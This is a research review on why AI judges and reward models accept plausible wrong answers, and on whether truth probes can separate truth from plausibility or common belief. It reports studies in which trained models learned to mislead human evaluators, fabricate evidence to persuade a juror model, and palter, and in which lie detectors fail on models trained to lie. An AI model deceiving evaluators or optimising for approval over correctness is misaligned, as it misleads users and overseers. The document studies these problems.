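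Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect", a plausible explanation led it to accept the same answer 36% to 39% of the time. With an empty explanation, the judge accepted the answer 10% of the time, so chance variation accounts for only part of these reversals.

Deliberate persuasion was no better than a plain justification at getting judges to accept wrong answers. Three models, including one of the judges, rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with the increase in wrong answers accepted. Threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and packing the justification with information lowered it by 14.4.

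The controls show that adding text to an answer does not by itself make judges lenient. Empty explanations made them slightly stricter, and mismatched ones made them so strict that they rejected more than half of the right answers. The judges apparently reacted to whether the explanation supported the answer, though the prompt asked only whether the final answer was correct for the image. They also used the image, since replacing it with a blank one lowered d' in 40 of 44 comparisons.

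Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from being misled. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one.

Two variations made the effect worse. In the first, 12 judges assessed answers about everyday scenes. They rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without a justification, 57.5% with a plain justification, and 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer. The box showed only where that object was, which it could do whether the answer was right or wrong. In the second, the researchers merged the explanation and the answer into a single response, as chatbots usually do. Explanations then raised six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, instead of about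 14.

### The judges that resisted

Plausible explanations lowered the threshold for accepting an answer in 12 of the 14 judges. The exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, resisted in different ways.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 64% to 68% when they came with a plausible one. Its threshold for accepting an answer rose by about 0.1 whether the explanation was plausible or empty, so the content seems to have made little difference. Plausible explanations made GPT-5.6 Luna better at telling right answers from wrong ones, raising d' by 0.2 to 0.5. But empty explanations also raised d' by 0.3, so the improvement did not necessarily come from what the explanations said. On the everyday scenes, though, plausible explanations led Luna to accept more wrong answers.

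A judge's resistance to plausible explanations depends on more than how well it answers the questions itself. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of them correctly, compared with 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but explanations lowered Gemini 3 Flash's rejection of wrong answers by 8 to 10 points.

The researchers set the commercial models to reason as little as possible, so these models might be harder to mislead when they can reason for longer. Requiring six of the open-weight judges to reason before giving a verdict helped only modestly, reducing the rise in their ratings of wrong answers from about 14 points to about 11.

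### Instructions that helped little

The researchers also tried adding a sentence to the judge's instructions. The table gives averages for ten judges facing persuasive explanations.

| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
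| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Without any explanation, these judges rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers, so even the best instruction recovered little more than a third of the loss. Most of the improvement came from Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. The other eight judges gained about 2 points on average.

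Instructing Gemma 3-12B to be conservative raised its rejection of wrong answers from 26% to 49%, but also raised its rejection of right answers from 10% to 25%. These rates give a d' of 0.64 both with and without the instruction, so the instruction did not help the model tell right answers from wrong ones. It only raised the model's threshold for accepting an answer, which the explanations had lowered.

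### Missing facts and invented ones

A related experiment suggests why a model that would notice a missing fact can still accept a believable falsehood. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) added unsupported premises to school-level maths problems. In one problem, which doesn't mention money, Jones has 14 items. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was changed to "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

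The two premises had equally little support, but only the price was usable. Across four models, usable premises lowered the share of replies calling the question unanswerable by 8 to 30 percentage points. The largest model, Gemma-4-26B, objected to 91% of the useless premises about people in the problem and 79% of the usable ones.

Madiraju describes this as checking sufficiency instead of validity. "Validity" here means support in the source, not truth or logical validity. The model has to deal with a missing price because the calculation can't continue without it, but it can continue with an invented price without having to check where the price came from.

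Using the price can be reasonable, since "given that" invites the listener to accept a premise for the sake of the question. Madiraju acknowledges this and notes that nobody had told the models to reject unsupported premises. Accepting such a premise is less excusable when it comes from a search result or another program. In a version with encyclopedia passages, models sometimes said that the passage itself contained the invented premise.

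A second test avoids the problem of polite acceptance, though it used only one small model, Gemma-4-E2B. Madiraju either deleted a number from a partly worked solution or replaced it with a wrong one. The model could have checked the wrong number against the original problem. When the number was near the end, the model recovered the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion but only 35% of the time after a replacement. It flagged 34% of the replaced numbers.

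Madiraju's test of judges does not support explaining the JUPE results in the same way. The judges saw worked solutions with either a step missing or a supporting fact invented, and had to decide whether the answer followed. Madiraju predicted that they would be more lenient towards the invented facts. The three smaller judges showed no difference, and Gemma-4-26B was more lenient towards the missing steps, passing 95% of those solutions and 71% of the ones with invented facts. Passing a missing step is often defensible, because a reader can fill it in, but even this judge passed most of the solutions with invented facts.

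### When an explanation should count

One could object that explanations should influence a judge. Teachers ask pupils to show their working, and mathematicians believe a surprising theorem because of its proof. A judge that ignored every explanation would have no way to accept a surprising truth it couldn't work out alone.

By Bayes' rule, an explanation supports an answer to the extent that it is more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. In JUPE, GPT-5.4 mini justified every answer on request, so only the content of a justification could be evidence that the answer was right. With justifications, the judges on average accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones. If they had used the content well, they would have accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

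A lower threshold for accepting answers can still be justified if most of the answers are right. At JUPE's average rates, the leniency that came with a plain justification would improve accuracy when fewer than about 46% of the answers were wrong, if both kinds of error matter equally. But the reason for leniency would then be the answering system's record, which would apply just as much to the answers it didn't explain.

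A judge should give weight to an explanation's content when it can check that content and the check would probably fail if the answer were wrong. For example, in the solar-cell experiment, Han and colleagues showed Opus the database system's queries and their results, so it could detect that a query had calculated a mean where the question required a median. Opus then accepted 26.0% of wrong answers, down from 46.6%. It also rejected more of the right answers, about 24% instead of 16%, but its correct verdicts rose from roughly 70% to 75% and its d' from about 1.1 to 1.3. Unlike most of the explanations in JUPE, the queries helped the judge distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

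A judge needs evidence that settles the question, not just relevant material. Across all six systems, showing Opus the retrieved material hardly improved its verdicts, because eight passages can't confirm a median over hundreds of devices. It also matters who chose the evidence. The writer of a justification starts from the answer and looks for support, whereas the grading method in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* searches for facts using the question alone, so the answer can't influence what the judge reads.

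An explanation can also count against an answer, such as when it misreads a chart. How much it should count depends on what the judge is grading. A response that reasons about a different chart deserves a poor mark overall, but its final answer may still be right. The judges in JUPE had to assess only the final answer, so they were wrong to reject 54% of the correct ones because of mismatched reasoning.

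The usual argument that Venus is on average the nearest planet to Earth sounds as plausible as the correct argument for Mercury, and it is simpler. To reject it, a judge has to notice that subtracting the radii of the orbits gives the distance at closest approach, not the average distance.

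## Reward models that favour plausible errors

An AI judge that accepts a plausible error misleads whoever reads its verdict. If developers use that verdict as a training reward, the trained model also becomes more likely to repeat the error.

### From preferences to rewards

Developers usually turn raters' choices between pairs of answers into reward-model scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

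P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer "Venus" to the correct answer, "Mercury", as the planet nearest to Earth on average. The best-fitting scores put "Venus" ahead by ln(4), or about 1.4 points. The formula doesn't account for truth, so more comparisons from similar raters would only make the estimate of the same wrong preference more precise.

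Developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. A small β lets training move them a long way to increase the reward.

Plausible errors can earn high rewards because raters can't check the answers and choose whatever sounds right. Raters may also like familiar text and favour it even when they consider two answers equally correct.

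### Raters who cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences makes models more correct or only more convincing. In their reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with two different reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In a programming task, they rewarded another small model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated human evaluators, who mostly tried a few simple tests.

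People then evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Readers could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Programmers could run each program and had ten minutes to evaluate it.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
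| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any setting, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The readers' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Less effort doesn't explain the errors, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

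Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. Some began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as its reason for agreeing. Other arguments quoted only the parts of the passage that supported their case or contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

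The trained programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was clear enough for evaluators to find the mistake.

### A flaw in the experiment

The reading experiment may show less about ordinary training than it first seemed to. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models never received the passage. The model being trained received only the first part, fewer than 500 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

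Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from the passages.

Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that shortened inputs are common in training software. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people without time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but their paper had not mentioned it.

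The criticism undermines the claim that standard training produces this result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the criticism does not undermine the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after this particular training. The flawed experiment is still informative about cases where neither the model nor its judge can determine the right answer. In those cases, training can still reward answers for sounding correct, even though it can't reward them for being correct. Supplying the missing evidence allowed the model to earn reward by answering correctly.

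Satisfaction and honesty can also diverge. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training, which rewarded satisfaction, raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the training increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with statements that are literally true). More of this language doesn't necessarily mean more false answers.

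### Rewards for changing a judge's mind

Rewarding a model directly for persuasion leads to much more fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so an AI auditor could look for claims the list did not support. After three rounds of argument, the prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for following the required format.

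In the harder version, the juror started at 10%. Before training, the two main prosecutor models raised this to about 59% and 47% on average, and after 100 training steps both raised it to about 96%. Meanwhile, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, tasks they were not trained on.

Honest arguments could also persuade the juror. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 arguments and found that logical appeals were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. But false information, misrepresentation and pressure to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so training increased whichever tactics worked.

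The prosecutor models did not always recognise their own fabrications. When shown a fixed set of fabricated claims, later versions accepted more of them as true than earlier versions did, and the error rate was even higher when they were asked mid-trial. Yet teaching the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly hardly changed how many dishonest or coercive tactics they used. Penalising those tactics more than halved their number, but it also made the models less persuasive and reduced false claims less than coercion.

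This reward was harsher than the one most chatbots face, because the prosecutor always had to argue for conviction, whereas a chatbot can often earn approval by finding the right answer. The two situations become more alike when the judge can't tell whether the answer is right.

### Raters who like familiar text

People may also prefer typical text for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and point to research on fluency and familiarity. They use it to explain why trained chatbots often give the same few answers, such as one joke about coffee over and over. Their model of the reward is

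r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The first term is the answer's true quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to the answer before preference training. The weight α measures how much raters reward typicality. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt.

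To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, then tested whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality separately with two base models, which have had no preference training, and got estimates of 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful.

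Two answers matched on correctness ratings may not be equally true, because raters could have mistaken a plausible error for a correct answer. The comparison also doesn't control for other qualities. A typical answer may deserve a higher helpfulness rating because it is clearer or more relevant.

### What the bias would do to a surprising truth

Suppose a question has two one-word answers, a plausible error with a probability of 0.6 before preference training and a surprising truth with a probability of 0.1. If α is 0.5, the error gains

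0.5 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.9

over the truth. If the truth is ahead by 0.5 in true quality, the error still has a net lead of about 0.4, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the truth wins only about 40% of comparisons. Without the bias it would win 62%.

Raters who can check the answer would probably rate the truth further ahead in quality. With a quality lead of 2, the truth would win about 75% of comparisons despite the bias. If raters see no difference in quality, their choice depends only on typicality and the truth wins 29%, so the bias is most harmful when raters can't check.

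Training can turn a modest bias in the reward into a large one in the answers. For the reward above, the model that best satisfies the training objective gives answers with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The first factor is the product of π_ref, which comes from the penalty for moving away from the original model, and π_ref^(α/β), which comes from the typicality reward. Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which sharpens the distribution toward answers that were already probable.

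In the example, the original model favours the error by 6 to 1. If β is 0.1 and the reward contains only true quality, the trained model favours the truth by about 25 to 1. Adding the typicality bias to this reward makes γ 6, and the trained model then favours the error by more than 300 to 1.

Applying this model to truth rather than style is an inference. Zhang and colleagues were explaining a loss of variety among answers of similar quality, and did not test whether raters prefer typical errors to atypical truths. The numbers in the example are invented, though α is close to their estimate.

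Their estimate is also hard to apply to longer answers, because the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, but they fitted α to the average log-probability per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer but can differ enormously for a long one. Suppose two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 per token in log-probability. With α at 0.5, the per-token version gives the more typical answer a negligible lead of 0.05. The whole-answer version gives it a lead of 10, enough to win practically every comparison. The estimate is therefore evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show how sharply training narrows the range of long answers.

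### Does training give judges a taste for predictable text?

If preference training teaches a model to write typical text, the model might also reward typical text when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (September 2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each family wrote short stories at successive stages of training, then judged pairs of the other family's stories.

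The models' writing became more predictable after training. Measured by a base model from the other family, OLMo-2's stories became 7% to 9% less surprising per token, and Zephyr's 24% to 25% less. But when the judges chose the better of two stories, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by even one percentage point on the best estimate. The statistical uncertainty allows for growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

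Training also made the judges give more weight to length when asked which story was "more creative", and made them unreliable at distinguishing a story from a scrambled copy of its words. One Zephyr judge preferred the scrambled copy 87% of the time. When asked which text was "better", every judge preferred the intact story at least 88% of the time.

These results are evidence against the idea that training reliably makes judges prefer typical text. Judges may already have some of this preference before training, since OLMo-2 slightly favoured predictable stories before any of the training tested here. The results also provide little evidence about how judges assess facts, because the test used short fiction and only ten writing prompts.

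They also do not directly contradict the typicality-bias model. The last training stage both families shared was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. This training can change how a model writes without changing its answers when it is asked to compare two stories. Under the sharpening formula, a small bias in the reward can also have a large effect on writing.

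The timing is harder to reconcile with preferences being the main cause. Almost all the drop in the outside reader's surprise came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before they had learned from any comparisons. However, imitation does not always make a model's answers too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), also from September, compared models' answers with human survey responses and solutions to programming problems. Some models were less varied than people and others more varied, and further training on human examples moved both kinds closer to the human level. But more examples of this kind don't remove a bias from preference data. Skobelev and colleagues note that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, because the raters really do prefer typical answers.

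A reward model's preference for predictable text may also be partly justified, because the unpredictable text it marks down may sometimes contain real mistakes. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality, but several contained contradictions, such as a clock that was a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next. They read eight pairs of stories without knowing how each story had been produced, and preferred the more predictable one in six.

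### Tests of correctness against style

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge prefers the correct answer when style is held as constant as possible. The researchers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming several times each, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs of one right and one subtly wrong answer. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not easily choose by writing style.

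Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than a single random guess on each pair would. The test was harder than that comparison suggests, because it showed each pair in both orders and counted a judge as wrong if its choice changed with the order. A judge that tossed a coin each time would pick the right answer twice in only a quarter of pairs. GPT-4o in particular was also at a disadvantage because the test used questions it had trouble answering itself.

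That result is now a historical baseline. In the solar-cell experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 caught most wrong answers without an answer key, but it also rejected many right ones. Its scores can't be compared with JudgeBench scores, because it assessed one answer at a time.

To measure how far a judge would favour a well-written error over a plainly written correct answer, a test needs the right and wrong answers, each in a plain and a polished version. A test that only compares answers in the same style can't measure this preference. JUPE did something similar by adding explanations to fixed answers, and found that the explanations made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

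Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.9 for a polished one. When it compares a right answer with a wrong one, it always ranks the wrong answer first if only that answer is polished. It ranks the right answer first in the other three combinations of polished and plain answers, so its accuracy across the four is 75%. A model trained on this reward would gain more by polishing a plain wrong answer than by correcting it.

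## Whether models represent truth separately from plausibility

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so polish can make up for an error. If language models had a separate internal signal for truth, developers could get around this by reading the signal when a model's verdict seemed to follow plausibility rather than truth, or by using it in training.

Researchers look for such signals in a model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far a statement's activations lie along it.

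A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. To check, researchers add a steering vector, a list of numbers that points in the probe's direction, to the model's activations as it runs. If the model then calls a false statement true, its verdicts depend on something along that direction.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

The distinction is sharpest in logic, where plausibility should have no influence at all. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, uses syllogisms, short arguments with two premises, such as these:

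- **Valid, with a false conclusion:** All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats.
- **Invalid, with a true conclusion:** No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines.

In the first argument, any canine would have to be both a cat and a dog, so the conclusion follows (assuming at least one canine exists). In the second, all three statements are true, but the premises establish only what dogs and canines are not, so the conclusion doesn't follow. People often accept arguments like the second one, a tendency called belief bias.

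Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms, half of them with conclusions that are true in the real world, and asked ten open-weight models which were valid. They measured the bias by a "content effect", where A is the model's accuracy on each group:

CE = ½ × [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if the verdicts follow plausibility entirely. The table gives results for two of the models.

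| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, answering at once | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% |
| **Content effect** | | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 |

Reasoning step by step cut Qwen3-14B's content effect to 0.014, which is almost nothing.

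When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it distinguished valid from invalid arguments fairly well, with a d' between 2 and 3 for both true and false conclusions. But its threshold c for calling an argument valid was about −1.0 for true conclusions and +0.9 for false ones, so it leaned toward answering "valid" when the conclusion was true and "invalid" when it was false.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from the training data, because most valid arguments that people write also have true premises. This makes a false conclusion a fair sign that something is wrong with an argument. But a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, and in these syllogisms the false premise is easy to see. It fully explains the false conclusion, so the conclusion is no reason to doubt the logic.

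### The directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for validity by averaging a model's activations just before it answered "valid" and subtracting the average just before it answered "invalid". They found a direction for plausibility the same way, using the model's "true" and "false" verdicts on single statements such as "Some dogs are cats".

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the layers where steering worked, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.64 for the two models in the table, though the paper elsewhere gives 0.48 as the lower end. Validity was much less similar to two control directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for whether a word names a broader category than another, with similarities between −0.17 and 0.13.

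Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed the models' verdicts on validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed their verdicts on truth. In nine of the ten models, steering across tasks in this way reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts at one or more layers.

Some of the similarity may come from the answer words. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations just before the model wrote its verdict, and "valid" and "true" are both words of approval with related meanings. The controls rule out an effect common to all two-way choices, but they don't fully rule out an effect of this overlap in meaning.

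The similarity also explains only part of the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. But step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect without making the directions significantly less similar. Presumably the model wrote out the logic and then relied on what it had written.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by steering. They took a model's average activations while it judged validity, subtracted its average activations while it judged truth, and added 1.5 times the difference to its activations when it judged syllogisms. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. It therefore made about as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes were spread more evenly between true and false conclusions.

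Qwen3-14B's content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The model's reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure is identical to its step-by-step score and may be a copying error. The researchers also chose which layer to steer by comparing the results, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

Training can remove the bias completely, at least in syllogisms. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose training penalised the bias. In a competition on such arguments, the system achieved 100% accuracy and no measurable content effect on three of the four tasks. On the hardest task, which added distracting premises in several languages, its accuracy was 89% and its content effect was 2.9 percentage points. However, a syllogism's validity depends only on its form, and there are only 64 possible combinations of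 premises, whereas no such rule determines which factual claims are true.

The syllogism study can't show whether models separate truth from plausibility, because it counts only true statements as plausible. The direction labeled plausibility could equally be a direction for truth, so the study shows only that models mix up validity with one or the other.

### Truth and probable text

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a truth direction in Llama 2 models using simple statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the two larger models, a probe trained on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than 95% accuracy, though these topics have little in common besides truth and falsehood.

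Steering also raised the model's confidence in false statements. The best vector for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model becomes as confident in a false statement as in a true one.

A sceptic could reply that the probe detects probable text, since "Paris is in France" is both true and common. Marks and Tegmark tested this in two ways:

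1. **They added the word "not".** After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model considers "France" the most probable country, which makes the statement false. Among statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and the probability of the text was +0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.
2. **They trained probes on probability alone.** They took 10,000 passages that made no factual claim and ended each with either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. Probes that learned to tell these apart did well on statements where truth and probability agree, but worse than chance on some where they conflict.

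So the models' internal signal for truth was more than a signal for probable text, but a text's probability may still influence verdicts. A steering vector built from the passages with probable and improbable endings scored about 0.7 at making a model judge false Spanish translations as true. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translation statements, but they could not fully explain the result.

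Adding "not" to a statement separates its truth from how typical its wording is, but not from its plausibility. "Paris is not in France" may have fairly probable wording, but it is both false and implausible.

Probes are less accurate when the false statements are plausible. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, replaced random false statements with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. The accuracy of a probe on Llama 2-7B fell from 83% to 74%, or to 77% if the probe was also trained on such statements. On the models' own answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 56% to 59%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

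The trivia result may reflect the models' limitations more than the probes'. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly about half the time, so the model may often have lacked the relevant knowledge. Both models were also small and are now old.

### Poor transfer and a third signal

Even with simple statements, probes often fail on a new topic. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They used the label "neither" for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because a model can't have learned anything about them.

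Three common kinds of probe did moderately well on the topic they were trained on and worse on the other two. They also confidently labelled many "neither" statements true or false. In some settings, asking the model directly was more accurate. The comparison is slightly unfair to these probes, because they were trained only to separate true statements from false ones, and the researchers counted an uncertain result as "neither".

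Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" that could use every token of a statement instead of only the last. Together, these probes transferred better to new topics. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, and "neither" had a signal of its own. Steering along the "true" direction affected the models' word choice nearly three times as much as steering along the direction from a probe like Marks and Tegmark's.

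The "neither" signal may partly reflect strange names, since "Staakess" is an odd word as well as an unknown city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing it on more natural gaps in knowledge, such as facts from after a model's training cutoff. Such tests would be especially useful for studying over-scepticism. When chatbots denied the capture of Maduro, they treated an event they had no record of as one that hadn't happened. A probe that can report only "true" or "false" would also have no way to mark such an event as unknown.

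### Signals that resemble truth

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B with examples where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The choices are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

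All but one of the earlier probes scored worse than chance on this test. A probe of Marks and Tegmark's kind had an AUC of 0.98 when the false answer was more probable, but 0.07 when the false answer was the one that followed instructions, meaning that it almost always ranked that answer above the true one.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this by adding training examples in which the instructions required a wrong answer. The new probe scored 1.00 on all three of their tests and 0.98 at recognising false statements when the model played characters such as a flat-earther. However, on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, another probe passed all three tests but scored only 0.17 when the model played characters, so other misleading signals probably remain.

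Probes are also less reliable when a model has to work something out. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), their accuracy can fall to chance when a statement requires counting items in a list of more than two. This seriously limits their use on surprising truths, which often take several steps to establish.

A related problem is detecting when a model states something it believes to be false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models. The detectors worked better on more capable models when researchers told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or word probabilities became much less accurate on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

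### The common-belief objection

Marks and Tegmark concede that they could not distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial. They credit the point to *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), which argues that even if language models have beliefs, probes of this kind are unlikely to find them. If every true example is also widely believed, a probe that detects common belief makes no mistakes in training, so training cannot correct it. It would then fail on surprising truths, where people most need it to be reliable.

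A probe might also detect what the model itself believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) favours this interpretation, and *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that after researchers train falsehoods into a model, probes can rate those falsehoods as true. A probe can't be expected to detect more than this, because a model's activations can't contain facts that the model has neither learned nor worked out. The useful question is whether the activations represent the model's own assessment of the evidence separately from its knowledge of what people think.

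*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that models separate truth from what people believed in the past. It compared false statements that people accepted in the time of a historical figure such as Darwin, including "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with statements that people of the time would also have called false.

A truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B gave false statements that people used to believe an average score of −1.10, and other falsehoods −0.97. Statements that were accepted in the past and are still considered true scored +0.41. A second probe distinguished the old beliefs from the other falsehoods with 95% accuracy, but its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. So the model had information about what people used to believe, but that information hardly affected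 the truth probe.

This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it. Sturgeon and colleagues labelled statements by today's consensus, so a probe that detected what educated people believe now would have given the same results. The role-playing test has a similar limit. It separates truth from one character's beliefs, but von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions the model answered correctly in its usual role, and these were mostly about well-known facts.

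### An experiment with surprising truths

To separate truth from common belief, researchers need claims where the two differ. The table uses the planets example again to show what a probe should output in each case.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Score if the probe detects truth | Score if it detects common belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus orbits closer to the Sun than Earth does. | Yes | Yes | High | High |
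| Saturn is on average the nearest planet to Earth. | No | No | Low | Low |
| Mercury is on average the nearest planet to Earth. | Yes | No | High | Low |
| Venus is on average the nearest planet to Earth. | No | Yes | Low | High |

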